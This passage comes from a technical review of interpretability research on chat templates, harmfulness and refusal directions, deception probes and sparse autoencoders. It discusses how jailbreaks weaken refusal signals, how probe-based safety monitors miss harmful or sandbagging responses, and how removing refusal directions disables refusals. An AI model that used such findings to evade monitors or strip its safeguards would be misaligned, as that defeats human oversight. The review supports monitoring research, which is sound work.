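| Chat at every token | 0 | 0 |

Patching the template tokens, a handful per conversation, removed about 50% of the divergence over the full reply and 70% over the first nine tokens. Replacing every token's activation with a version that included the crosscoder's reconstruction of the chat activation removed 59% and 78%. These results are consistent with many of the crosscoder's chat-only latents firing mainly on template tokens.

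The nine tokens are the second through the tenth. Minder and colleagues left out the first because the model predicts it at the last template token, where the hybrid contains the chat model's own activation, so the divergence for the first token would always be close to zero.

The experiment locates much of the difference between the two models, but the template tokens may not be its source. By layer 13, the chat model could already have moved information about the request into those positions. Copying its activations there would also copy that information and anything the model has computed from it.

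Some of the baseline divergence of 0.482 may arise because the chat model's later layers receive activations unlike those they were trained on. Dumas and colleagues nevertheless treat any reduction from the baseline as a share of the behavioural difference between the models. If the base model's activations are especially abnormal at template tokens, replacing them with the chat model's would reduce the divergence even if the template tokens had little to do with chat behaviour. Patching the same number of ordinary tokens would be a useful comparison, as would the reverse hybrid, with base activations at template tokens and chat activations elsewhere.

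Both models received templated text, so the experiment covers only the two templated cells. It also measures predictions along replies that the chat model had already written. A hybrid that wrote its own reply could diverge further, since an early difference would change everything after it. Even in this setup, about half of the divergence over the full reply remains, so a probe that reads only template tokens could miss much of what post-training changed.

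### Harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

If template tokens collect information for the reply, a probe that reads them may measure something different from a probe that reads the user's words, even with the same training labels. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested this for harmful requests by comparing the last token of the user's instruction with the last token of the whole prompt, which in chat models belongs to the template.

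Models usually refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, so for most requests an activation could reflect either harmfulness or refusal. Zhao and colleagues therefore built one cluster of activations from harmful requests that the model refused and another from harmless requests that it answered. They then checked which cluster was closer to the activations from harmful requests that the model answered and from harmless requests that it refused.

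| Request | At the last instruction token, closer to | At the last template token, closer to |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, but the model answers | harmful requests | answered requests |
| Harmless, but the model refuses | harmless requests | refused requests |

The activations at the instruction's last token grouped by harmfulness, and those at the end of the template grouped by whether the model would refuse. A researcher who labels requests "harmful" or "harmless" and probes the template's last token may think the probe detects harm when it mostly predicts refusal. A harm probe and a refusal probe would give the same results on ordinary requests but different results on *jailbreaks*, prompts written to get past a model's refusals. For some types of jailbreak, the refusal signal was weak while the harmfulness signal stayed strong.

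A safety monitor based on the refusal signal would probably miss harmful requests that the model fails to refuse. A classifier based on the harmfulness clusters in Qwen2 was right on 75% of jailbreaks that used persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3 8B, which was trained specifically to detect unsafe content.

Zhao and colleagues chose these positions after noticing that chat models refused harmful instructions significantly less often without the template tokens that follow the instruction. Removing those tokens can't change the activation at the instruction's last token, which comes before them. A harmfulness probe there would therefore give the same score with or without them, even as refusals dropped. In a four-cell comparison, a researcher who saw only the drop in refusals might wrongly conclude that the model no longer represents the harm in plain text.

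The two directions also have a low cosine similarity, about 0.1 in Llama 2 according to Zhao and colleagues. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports 0.16 for the newer GPT-OSS. In that model, the harm direction taken from the instruction token separated harmful from harmless requests by about five standard deviations. But a low cosine similarity between directions from different positions is weak evidence of two separate concepts, because a model could encode one concept along different directions at different tokens.

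Steering gives better evidence. Adding either direction made models refuse harmless requests, so Zhao and colleagues couldn't distinguish the directions by refusals alone. They appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm, which the model was to answer with "Certainly" or "No". The model normally answers "No" for a harmless request. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

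The first result is persuasive because "Certainly" is the opposite of a refusal, so the harmfulness direction must do more than trigger refusal words. The second is more ambiguous, because an unchanged "No" could mean that the model still judges the request harmless, as Zhao and colleagues conclude, or that the refusal direction makes words like "No" more likely. Their example of a harmful request fits the latter explanation, since adding the refusal direction there changed "Certainly" to "No". When a reader raised a similar point, Zhao and colleagues replied that "refusal direction" is mainly a functional name and that the direction may work at the shallow level of refusal tokens.

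### Truth directions when the conversation continues

The role of a fixed position such as "the last token" can also change as a conversation gets longer. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens turned 5,202 true and false statements on six topics into three conversational formats in which an assistant tells the truth or a lie. They then made versions of each format with more text at the end. The probe read the last token in every version. To rule out results that depended on familiar topics, they trained the probe on five topics and tested it on the sixth.

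The move from bare statements to dialogue doesn't fully explain the failure on longer conversations, because probes trained on one of the short conversational formats did equally poorly when small talk followed the lie. The same pattern appeared in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct, and another type of probe, designed to handle both affirmative and negated statements, failed similarly.

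Ichmoukhamedov and Martens also plotted the activations on the plane in which the short conversations' activations varied most. The longer conversations looked drastically different and covered so small an area that the researchers had to enlarge the plot. They had already centred each format, so a shifted intercept can't explain this. A smaller gap between true and false is a more likely explanation, and would be a failure of metric invariance.

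They suggest that small talk weakens the last token's attention to the lie. That would explain why a closing request to check for lies helped so much, although it slightly reduced transfer among the short formats. But the information is still in the model. The longer conversations are the short ones with text added afterwards, and later text can't change earlier activations, so a probe applied at the token where the short conversation ended would do exactly as well in both.

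A monitor doesn't know in advance which token holds the information. It has to score many tokens and combine the results, or add a fixed request at the end and rely on the model to carry the information forward. The request slightly changes what the probe measures, because the probe then reads the model's response to being asked about lies. The assistant's lines in these datasets were also prepared in advance, so the probes detected false statements in a conversation, not the model's own decision to lie.

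The best layer for a probe can also vary. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* found that truth directions emerged in earlier layers for factual tasks and in later layers for reasoning tasks. A probe that fails at one token and layer may therefore succeed at another, so researchers testing the chat template should check several layers before concluding that the direction is gone.

### Averaging over tokens

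Many probes avoid choosing a token by *pooling*, or combining activations from several tokens, most simply by averaging them. Because a linear probe's score for an average activation equals the average of its scores, the effect of length is easy to calculate. If k of a reply's n tokens belong to a lie, then

pooled score = (k/n) × average score on the lie + (1 − k/n) × average score on the rest

Suppose the lie takes up 10 tokens that score 4 on average, and the rest of the reply scores 0. A 40-token reply gets a pooled score of 1.0, and a 200-token reply containing the same lie gets 0.2. A threshold set on short replies would miss the long one. If a format adds option letters or headings that the probe happens to score highly, the pooled score rises whether or not the reply contains a lie. Template tokens, if included in the average, may outweigh an answer as short as five tokens.

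A 2026 experiment on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct shows that the choice of pooling can strongly affect a result. The experimenter trained deception probes on 287 role-playing responses and tested them on 912 responses to multiple-choice questions, some of which involved *sandbagging*, or deliberately doing badly on a test. One probe averaged over the whole response, and another over only the last four tokens. The experimenter scored each response as written and again after replacing it with a fixed sentence stating only the chosen answer.

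| Tokens averaged | AUROC, original response | AUROC, fixed sentence | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 0.221 | 0.428 | +0.207 |
| Last four tokens | 0.577 | 0.385 | −0.192 |

A standard format improved transfer for the probe that averaged over the whole response but worsened it for the probe that used only the last four tokens. A paper that tested only one probe would therefore reach a conclusion about format that the other probe contradicts. Neither probe worked well in any condition. On the original responses, the whole-response probe usually scored honest responses above deceptive ones, the reverse of the correct order.

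The fixed sentence also removed the reasoning in the original responses, which their labels were partly based on, and always put the answer near the end, so layout alone may not explain the changes. The effect may not be general either, since the fixed sentence made almost no difference under whole-response averaging in an exploratory test on Gemma-2-9B-it.

The code for this experiment originally had a template error. Some training examples included the beginning of the assistant's reply, and the code put the rest in a new assistant message instead of continuing the same one. Correcting this only slightly reduced the difference between the two changes in AUROC, from 0.400 to 0.395. Such an error is easy to miss because the visible words stay the same, but printing the full token sequence for a few examples, with the pooled tokens marked, would reveal it.

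## Carrying directions from a base model to its post-trained version

When the prompt, template and token position stay fixed, any remaining difference in a probe's scores comes from the model. A common case is a direction found in a base model that someone wants to use in its post-trained version. Four measurements show how much carries over:

1. Fit a direction in each model with the same prompts, layer and token position. The post-trained model's own direction is the *native* direction.
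2. Compute the cosine similarity of the two directions. To see how much of the difference could be sampling error, refit the native direction on resampled prompts and compare the results with each other.
3. Apply the base probe, with its threshold, to the post-trained model's activations, and compare it with the native probe on held-out prompts.
4. Add the base direction to the post-trained model's activations, or remove it, and compare the effect with that of the native direction and of a random direction of the same length.

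The cosine measures only how closely the two directions align. The frozen probe tests whether the old direction still separates the classes, and the intervention tests whether it affects the model's behaviour. Transfer may work one way but not the other, so the probe and intervention tests are worth repeating from the post-trained model to the base.

The comparison needs the native probe because post-training can make a property easier to read. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026), truth probes fitted on Qwen2.5-Instruct models had 0.60–0.87 times the error of probes fitted on base models of the same size, with the same template. A base probe that keeps its old accuracy on the new model may therefore still be much less accurate than a native probe.

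The random direction controls for effects that any large disturbance would produce. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* reports that adding a harmfulness direction to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reversed 23% of the model's judgements. In a repeat that matched the vector's length to a random control, adding the harmfulness direction reversed none.

### The angle is a poor guide to transfer

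In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) tested probes for harmful requests on four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and two post-trained versions of each. One version was the developer's chat model. The other was a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by *distillation*, which here means fine-tuning the base model on 800,000 examples curated with DeepSeek's R1 model. The probes' training prompts came from XSTest, which pairs harmless requests such as "How can I kill a Python process?" with harmful ones that use the same alarming words. Every model received the same plain text, and each test used types of prompt that the probe had not been trained on.

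| Base model | Successor | Angle between directions | Base probe in base model (AUROC) | Base probe in successor | Native probe in successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | chat | 34° | 0.878 | 0.872 | 0.899 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | distilled | 35° | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | chat | 24° | 0.908 | 0.925 | 0.948 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | distilled | 35° | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 |
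| Qwen2.5-14B | chat | 17° | 0.899 | 0.926 | 0.951 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | distilled | 31° | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | chat | 17° | 0.931 | 0.938 | 0.948 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | distilled | 31° | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 |

The base probes worked about as well in the successors as in the base models, and only slightly worse than the native probes. The angles, which compare differences in means, had no clear relation to the change in AUROC. Directions that Tsatsos built from labels unrelated to safety, such as how the prompt began, rotated by similar amounts under distillation, so the angles were not unusual.

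If each class were spread equally in all directions, a probe at an angle θ to the best direction would have cos θ times the best direction's gap-to-noise ratio. For the distilled models, the base probes would then keep 82–86% of the native probes' ratio, but they kept 88–98%. Part of the rotation is probably in directions along which the prompts barely vary, so it has little effect on the scores.

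A cosine weighted by the covariance of the test activations takes this into account:

cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa × bᵀΣb)

This measure is the correlation between the scores that probes a and b give to the same texts. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that it almost perfectly predicted how well truth probes transferred between datasets (R² = 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary cosine). They tested it on one model, so its usefulness for comparing a base model with its post-trained version is still a reasonable guess. Ordinary cosines can also be unstable. When Tsatsos computed them without rescaling the coordinates, they ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 within one model family, because a few coordinates with very large values dominated them.

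Thresholds carried over less well than rankings. On a second dataset, OR-Bench, the base probes at their default threshold flagged 29–42% of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. In the distilled models, they flagged 38–68% of the same prompts, although AUROC changed by no more than 0.042. This looks like a failure of scalar invariance, with many scores moving upwards together. Even before the transfer, the probes in one family barely outperformed a classifier that saw only the text of the OR-Bench prompts (0.669 against 0.640).

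### Truth directions carry over on plain facts

Du and colleagues ran both the probe test and the intervention test for truthfulness. They fitted difference-in-means probes on five sets of statements and tested them on a sixth, rotating through all six. For the interventions, they asked the model whether a statement was true and added or subtracted the truth direction to reverse its answer. The effect is the change in P(TRUE) − P(FALSE) as a share of the largest possible change, so 1 means the model became certain of the opposite answer. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B.

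| Statements about | Base probe in base model | Base probe in Instruct | Native probe in Instruct | Effect of base direction in Instruct | Effect of native direction in Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 81.1% | 95.9% | 94.7% | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Spanish words | 97.2% | 98.9% | 95.2% | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Inventors | 92.7% | 92.2% | 88.7% | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Animal classes | 97.2% | 96.5% | 98.8% | 0.83 | 0.79 |
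| Chemical symbols | 92.0% | 95.1% | 96.2% | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Scientific facts | 77.1% | 80.9% | 82.5% | 0.66 | 0.62 |

In the Instruct model, the base probe's accuracy was always within four points of the native probe's, and on three datasets it was higher. Interventions with the two probes also had closely matching effects. Mistral-7B gave similar results, with differences of at most five points in accuracy and 0.02 in intervention effect.

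These results support configural invariance and show that the base direction is still usable for both readout and control, but they don't show that the scores are invariant. On cities, the same probe was 81% accurate in the base model and 96% accurate in the Instruct model, so the distribution of scores must have changed. It is also unclear whether the threshold carried over. Du and colleagues give the probe without an offset, as σ(t · h), where t is the truth direction and σ turns the score into a probability. If they used raw activations, the high accuracy is evidence that the intercept stayed roughly in place. If they first centred each model's activations, it is evidence only about the direction.

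The tests cover short factual statements, but post-training seems to have changed how truth relates to other kinds of honesty. Ying and colleagues trained probes on several kinds of plain true and false statements and tested them on *sycophantic lying*, where a model abandons its original answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. The AUROC was 0.74 in base Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, but 0.59 and 0.62 in the chat versions. Each probe was trained on the same model it was tested on, so moving probes between models did not cause the drop. Validating a base model's truth probe on facts about cities would not reveal this drop.

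### Refusal directions carry over much less well

Du and colleagues computed a refusal direction in each model from 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts. They then added the directions to the activations while the models responded to 100 other harmless requests. The table shows how many requests the models refused.

| Model | Nothing added | Base direction | SFT direction | Model's own direction |
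|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B base | 1% | 59% | – | 59% |
| Llama-3.1-8B SFT | 1% | 85% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 8% | 98% | 100% |
| Qwen1.5-0.5B chat | 3% | 27% | – | 68% |
| Gemma-2-9B chat | 2% | 9% | – | 75% |

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the base model's refusal direction had almost no effect, while the SFT model's worked nearly as well as Instruct's own. The SFT model comes from the separate Tülu 3 project, which fine-tuned the same base model on its own data, so it is not an earlier stage of Instruct. Two independent rounds of post-training therefore produced refusal directions that are almost interchangeable for this purpose, although neither closely resembles the base model's.

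The base direction isn't inert, since it made the SFT model refuse 85% of harmless requests, even more than in the base model. Du and colleagues suggest that the SFT model is more prone to refuse, and that preference training may have reduced this tendency in Instruct. The two models also differ in their other training data, so this comparison can't isolate the cause. Removing the base direction left the SFT model's refusals of harmful requests at 99%. A direction can thus trigger a behaviour in a model that doesn't normally depend on it. (Removing the SFT model's own direction reduced refusals only to 79%, so no single direction may control them.)

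Qwen's results are mixed, although Du and colleagues count it as another failure. Removing the base direction from the chat model lowered refusals of harmful requests from 85% to 13%, while removing the native direction lowered them to 4%. In Gemma, the refusal rate was 87% after removing the base direction and 0% after removing the native one. Vector length may explain why Qwen's base direction had much more effect when removed than when added. Du and colleagues added each direction at its original length, so a short vector would have had a weaker effect, whereas removal depends only on where the vector points.

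The prompts and token positions differed too. Post-trained models used their official chat templates, and base models used whichever template gave the best output. For the Llama base model, this was plain "User:" and "Assistant:" labels. Its direction came from the fourth-last token, while Instruct's came from the last. The fourth-last token, counting back from the colon after "Assistant", is at or near the end of the user's request. Zhao and colleagues found that activations at the end of the request grouped by harmfulness, while those at the end of the template grouped by refusal. The low cosine between Llama's base and Instruct directions may therefore be partly due to the difference in position.

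In Qwen, both models had the same template and token position, and the base direction carried over best. This could be a coincidence, since there were only three model families. Refitting the Llama directions at matching positions would help check this and take little compute.

### Whether the base model's direction measures refusal

The Llama base model refused only 21% of harmful prompts and 1% of harmless ones, so a difference in means between the two sets may mostly reflect harmfulness. Suppose harmfulness adds a vector a to the activation and a coming refusal adds a vector r. If the model refuses a share p₁ of harmful prompts and p₀ of harmless ones,

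difference in means = a + (p₁ − p₀) r

With the refusal rates from Du and colleagues, the weight on r is 0.20 in the base model and 0.98 in Instruct. If a and r are perpendicular and equally long, the two directions have a cosine of 0.84 even when both models encode harmfulness and refusal identically. Du and colleagues found much lower similarity, so the refusal rates can't explain the whole difference. But they make the base direction a poor measure of refusal, which would be a failure of configural invariance. A better design would compare harmful requests that the base model refuses with those it answers.

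The same difference between harm and refusal would reconcile Du's results with those of Tsatsos. Tsatsos found that a base direction could still separate harmful requests from harmless ones, while Du and colleagues found that in most cases a base direction did not control refusals.

*Base LLMs refuse too* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) found that three base models refused 48% of harmful requests on average, compared with 90% for their chat versions. Qi and colleagues had already found refusals in two other base models. In Gemma 2 9B and Qwen1.5 0.5B, adding the chat model's refusal direction to the base model made it refuse more, and Kissane and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning had strengthened an existing mechanism. Du and colleagues used the same two model pairs and found that directions from the base models had limited effects in the chat models. Directions may transfer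 more easily from chat to base than from base to chat, but only Kissane and colleagues tuned the strength of the added vector, so the difference may be smaller than these results suggest.

Meta trained the third model, LLaMA 1 7B, on web text from before ChatGPT's release, so it can't have learned to refuse from ChatGPT's answers. It still refused about half of the harmful requests, but steering it with its own direction often produced what Kissane and colleagues call "incompetent refusals", where the model says it doesn't understand or can't help. Keyword counts don't distinguish these from other refusals. Du and colleagues' list includes "I don't" and "I am not", so some of the 59% in the table may be incompetent refusals. Even in chat models, refusal may not be a single construct. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) studied 11 refusal directions in Gemma-2-9B-IT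 that produced different kinds of refusal.

Readers of the post also questioned whether the newer base models were really base models. They pointed out that Google had filtered unsafe text out of Gemma 2's training data, and that Qwen2, the successor to the Qwen model in the study, had been pretrained partly on instruction data. In a follow-up test, Pythia 12B, an older model trained on a public dataset, refused 13% of the time with plain speaker labels. Adding a system message about a helpful and polite assistant raised the rate to 100%, though many of these refusals were again incompetent. A base model's refusal rate and any direction computed from its responses therefore depend heavily on the prompt.

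### The largest change usually comes with supervised fine-tuning

Openly released models let researchers test each stage of post-training separately. In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Labunets (2026) compared the stages of OLMo-2-1B. The base model barely refused, and adding or removing its refusal direction had a negligible effect. The SFT model had a working refusal direction, and the refusal directions at later stages stayed closely aligned with it.

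Other properties show a similar pattern. Heidari and colleagues fitted evaluation-awareness directions at each training stage of two Olmo models. The base direction had a cosine of 0.72 with the post-trained directions in the 7B model and 0.83 in the 32B model, while the post-trained directions had cosines of at least 0.998 with one another. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), the accuracy of probes for information given earlier in the prompt rose from 0.787 in the base OLMo-2-7B to 0.953 after SFT, then levelled off.

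The size of the first step varies greatly between properties, so a good result for one property is little reason to skip the test for another. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) computed directions for valence, roughly how good or bad something is, in OLMo-2-32B. The base and post-trained directions had cosine similarities above 0.995.

The training method also affects the refusal direction. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B in three ways: on example answers, on answers preceded by reasoning about whether the request was safe, and on pairs of better and worse answers. All three methods moved the refusal direction away from the base model's. In every model, training with reasoning produced the most distinct direction of the three.

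Sampling error probably doesn't explain this. When Nguyen, Dras and Naseem resampled the prompts, the cosines between refitted directions stayed above 0.9, except in the early and middle layers of the post-trained Qwen3 models, where they fell to 0.7–0.8. The data were not perfectly matched, because training on pairs required a different selection of prompts. The cosines also don't measure whether a base probe would still work in the new models.

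### Why transfer can work in only one direction

Du and colleagues studied where a model stores factual knowledge. They took pairs of statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France" and asked the model whether each was true. While the model processed the false statement, they replaced one activation with the corresponding one from the true statement. If this moved the answer towards "TRUE", that layer and token carried relevant knowledge. They repeated the swap at every layer and token to map where the knowledge was stored.

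For Llama-3.1-8B, the base model's map correlated with those of its post-trained versions at 0.979 or higher on every dataset. For Mistral-7B, the correlations were at least 0.968 on all datasets except one, where the SFT model classified most false statements as true. The method probably makes the maps look more alike than they are, because Du and colleagues set all values in the lower half of the range to zero before comparing them. Values at individual locations still differed by up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Matching locations are evidence of configural invariance only, since two models can store a fact in the same place in different forms.

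Du and colleagues then swapped activations between the base and post-trained models. Base activations nearly always worked in the post-trained model, but post-trained activations often failed in the base model. They conclude that post-training keeps the old representations usable while adding new ones.

An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose the base model represents a true statement as 2 units along a direction u and answers "TRUE" if the amount along u exceeds 1.5. The post-trained model represents it as 1 unit along u and 2 along a new direction v, and answers "TRUE" if the sum exceeds 1.5. Putting a base activation into the post-trained model gives a sum of 2, so it answers "TRUE". Putting a post-trained activation into the base model gives only 1, which is below the threshold, because v has no effect there. A frozen probe along u would still rank statements correctly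 in the post-trained model, but the gap between true and false would be half as large, which violates metric invariance.

A direction from a base model can control a behaviour that the base model lacks. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied *backtracking*, where a reasoning model stops and tries another approach, often after writing "Wait". They ran the same reasoning texts through Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek's distilled version of it, and computed a direction in each model from tokens shortly before the backtracking. The two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.74. Either one made the distilled model backtrack more, but neither did so in the base model.

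Ward and colleagues infer that fine-tuning gave an existing representation a new use. They measured the share of words such as "wait" and "hmm". Random noise also raised this share, though much less than the base direction did. The base direction did not cleanly track backtracking when used as a probe.

Transfer can also be partial. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) trained vectors that improve mathematical reasoning when added to a model. In three groups of models, vectors swapped between the base and instruction-tuned versions gave 28–38% of the gain that the receiving model got from its own vectors.

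### Circuits before and after fine-tuning

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) found more continuity in an early study of whole circuits, *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*. They identified 72 attention heads that Llama-7B uses to recall which box contains which object. Without any adjustment, the same heads recovered 97% of full accuracy in a version fine-tuned on conversations, and 88–89% in two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic. Random sets of the same number of heads recovered almost none.

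The arithmetic versions reached 82% accuracy on the task, compared with 66% for Llama-7B. Their circuits had 175 heads and included nearly all of the original ones. Copying activations from the fine-tuned models into Llama-7B's circuit improved its performance, so transfer back to the base model worked here, unlike in many of Du's tests. This may be because the arithmetic training had refined an ability the base model already had, so its circuit could use the new activations.

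A circuit can also survive training that suppresses the behaviour it supports. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) found that, across 12 models, the same small set of attention heads takes part in both lying and agreeing with a user's false claims. Meta's further post-training between Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B reduced such agreement about tenfold, but the shared heads remained, and intervening on them had a stronger effect than before.

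## Comparing sparse autoencoder features in base and chat models

Refitting a truth or refusal direction in a new model takes a few hundred labelled prompts, whereas training a sparse autoencoder, which contains tens of thousands of directions or more, can take hundreds of millions of tokens. Reusing a base model's autoencoder on the chat model would avoid this training and keep the labels that researchers have already given its latents, but those labels are useful only if the latents have the same meaning in the chat model.

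### Reusing a base model's autoencoder

In July 2024, researchers took three pairs of base and chat models, trained one sparse autoencoder on a middle layer of each model, and then swapped the autoencoders within each pair. The test text came from the Pile, a public collection of pretraining text, and had no chat template.

They used two measures of quality. For the first, they replaced the model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and computed

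loss recovered = (loss with zeros − loss with reconstruction) / (loss with zeros − normal loss)

where the loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token, and "with zeros" means with the activations set to zero. The second measure was the share of the activations' variance that the reconstruction explains. The table shows the results for the chat models.

| Chat model | Autoencoder trained on | Active latents per token | Loss recovered | Rise in loss | Variance explained |
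|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | chat model | 101 | 99.01% | 0.08 | 69.2% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | base model | 126 | 98.85% | 0.10 | 60.9% |
| Qwen1.5 0.5B chat | chat model | 27 | 95.75% | 0.43 | 76.1% |
| Qwen1.5 0.5B chat | base model | 18 | 97.64% | 0.24 | 59.2% |
| Gemma v1 2B chat | chat model | 60 | 99.40% | 0.06 | 79.1% |
| Gemma v1 2B chat | base model | 219 | 25.32% | 6.99 | −1,499% |

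On Mistral, the base autoencoder recovered almost as much of the loss as the chat autoencoder, but it explained 8 percentage points less variance. Loss recovered can be high even when a reconstruction raises the loss substantially, because the baseline is the loss with activations set to zero. For Mistral, zeroing the activations raises the loss from 1.70 to 10.37, so a reconstruction that raises it by 0.87 still recovers 90%. On Qwen, each autoencoder scores better than the other on one of the two measures.

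On Gemma v1, the sparse autoencoder's reconstruction was worse than always guessing the average activation. The weights of the model's base and chat versions differ by an unusually large amount, which the researchers think explains the result.

The table also leaves out activations with extremely large norms, which made up less than 1% of the total and came mostly from the start-of-sequence marker and line breaks. When the researchers included them, the base autoencoder's explained variance fell to 32.2% on Mistral and −160% on Qwen. These tokens may matter more in chats than in web text, because many templates put a line break after each role name.

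A small amount of extra training repaired this. After training on 5 million activations from the chat model, Mistral's base autoencoder explained 65.4% of the variance with the large activations included, compared with 69.4% for the chat autoencoder. Training from scratch used 800 million tokens. The researchers did not try the extra training on Gemma or check whether the latents kept their labels during it.

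Later work found that base autoencoders often transfer well. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) tested six models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families at three depths. In the base model, moving from web text to chats raised the unexplained variance by about 5%. Switching to the chat model's activations added only another 2–3%. Most of the loss appears before the model changes, so a base autoencoder's poorer fit in chats is weak evidence that post-training changed the model. The Qwen2.5 models showed hardly any loss, which Galichin and colleagues attribute to conversations in the base models' training data.

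How well autoencoders transfer can also depend on layer depth. *DLM-Scope* (2026) studied Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which fills in masked tokens instead of generating text from left to right. Autoencoders trained on the base model transferred well to the instruction-tuned version at five of the six layers tested, but not at the deepest.

### Good reconstruction is weak evidence about meaning

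A sparse autoencoder reconstructs an activation by summing the contributions of many latents. Its dictionary has far more directions than the activation has dimensions, so different sets of latents can produce nearly the same sum. The autoencoder can therefore reconstruct the chat model's activations well while using different latents than it would for the base model.

Even in a single model, good reconstruction doesn't guarantee meaningful latents. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare. Four types of autoencoder each explained 71% of the variance, but one recovered 43% of the features and the other three only 7–9%, almost all of them among the most common. A concept that rarely occurs in the training text could easily have no latent of its own.

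Korznikov and colleagues compared normal autoencoders with partly random ones on real activations. On a measure of interpretability, the partly random versions scored 0.87 and the normal ones 0.90. On a test of editing facts, the scores were 0.73 and 0.72. One partly random version required every dictionary direction to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. This restriction is looser than it sounds, because a direction can still reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with almost any target. The comparison is therefore better evidence that the usual scores are insensitive than that trained latents are meaningless.

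Galichin and colleagues looked directly at which latents were active. They ran the same web text through the base and chat models and kept the tokens where the two activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9, about 13–17% of the total. For each token they computed

intersection ratio = latents active in both models / latents active in either model

The ratio ranged from 0.1 to 0.5 across models and layers. The autoencoders activate 100 latents per token, so the two models shared about 18 to 67 of them. The reconstruction of the chat activation was still closer to the chat activation than the base activation was. Galichin and colleagues use the term *feature drift* to mean that the dictionary remains usable but fine-tuning changes when its latents are active.

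The ratio needs a control for how easily the active set changes. These autoencoders keep only the 100 highest-scoring latents, so a small shift in the activation can swap many latents near the cut-off. Adding random noise as large as the difference between the models and counting how many latents change would show how much of the turnover is specific to fine-tuning.

Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, reports a similar contrast for Gemma 3 1B. Chopra fine-tuned the model on 2,000 examples of judging whether one sentence follows from another. At layer 22, the average cosine similarity before and after fine-tuning was 0.960 for the activations but only 0.557 for the autoencoder's latents. (The starting model was already instruction-tuned, so the experiment concerns a later update rather than the step from base to chat.) Similar gaps appeared after training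 on mathematics and on refusing harmful requests.

Chopra concludes that the activations look similar despite a large underlying change. However, the cosine between them may overstate their similarity. Activations often share a large constant part. If its squared length is 24 times that of the part that varies between texts, two activations with unrelated varying parts still have a cosine of 24/25, or 0.96. Subtracting the mean activation before computing the cosine would make the two numbers easier to compare.

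Testing one latent is simpler because its value before ReLU or top-k selection is w · h + b, which is the score of a linear probe. A researcher with labelled texts can run the same invariance tests on it as on a probe. The value after top-k selection is less suitable because it can become zero just because other latents scored higher.

*Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) tested whether individual latents from public autoencoders trained on a Gemma base model still worked in the instruction-tuned model. One latent that detects incorrect code had an F1 score of 0.821 in the base model and 0.772 in the tuned one. Steering at the same strength along a direction for correct code fixed 4.04% of errors in the base model and 2.93% in the tuned one. Both directions kept much of their usefulness in the tuned model but were somewhat less effective.

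Results for refusal in Gemma 2 2B were less reassuring. Galichin and colleagues used the base autoencoder to pick the 64 latents that responded most to harmful requests compared with harmless ones, once in the base model and once in the chat model. Only five latents were on both lists. A combination of the chat model's 64 had a cosine similarity of 0.51 with the refusal direction, yet removing that combination lowered the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%. Removing a combination of the base model's 64 lowered it only to about 70%. The base autoencoder contains directions that control refusal in the chat model, but choosing latents by their behaviour in the base model would have missed most of them.

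Part of this difference may come from the prompt format. Galichin and colleagues took activations from the chat model at the last template token and from the base model at a plain line break after the instruction. Harmfulness and refusal can be read at different tokens, so the two lists might overlap more if both models received the same format.

### A base-model autoencoder on GPT-4o

A dictionary trained on the base model can still be useful for studying the chat model when the researcher checks the latents that matter. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, trained an autoencoder with 2.1 million latents on the base version of OpenAI's GPT-4o and applied it to the post-trained version. They were studying *emergent misalignment*, where fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code or wrong advice about car maintenance,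 makes a model give malicious answers to unrelated questions.

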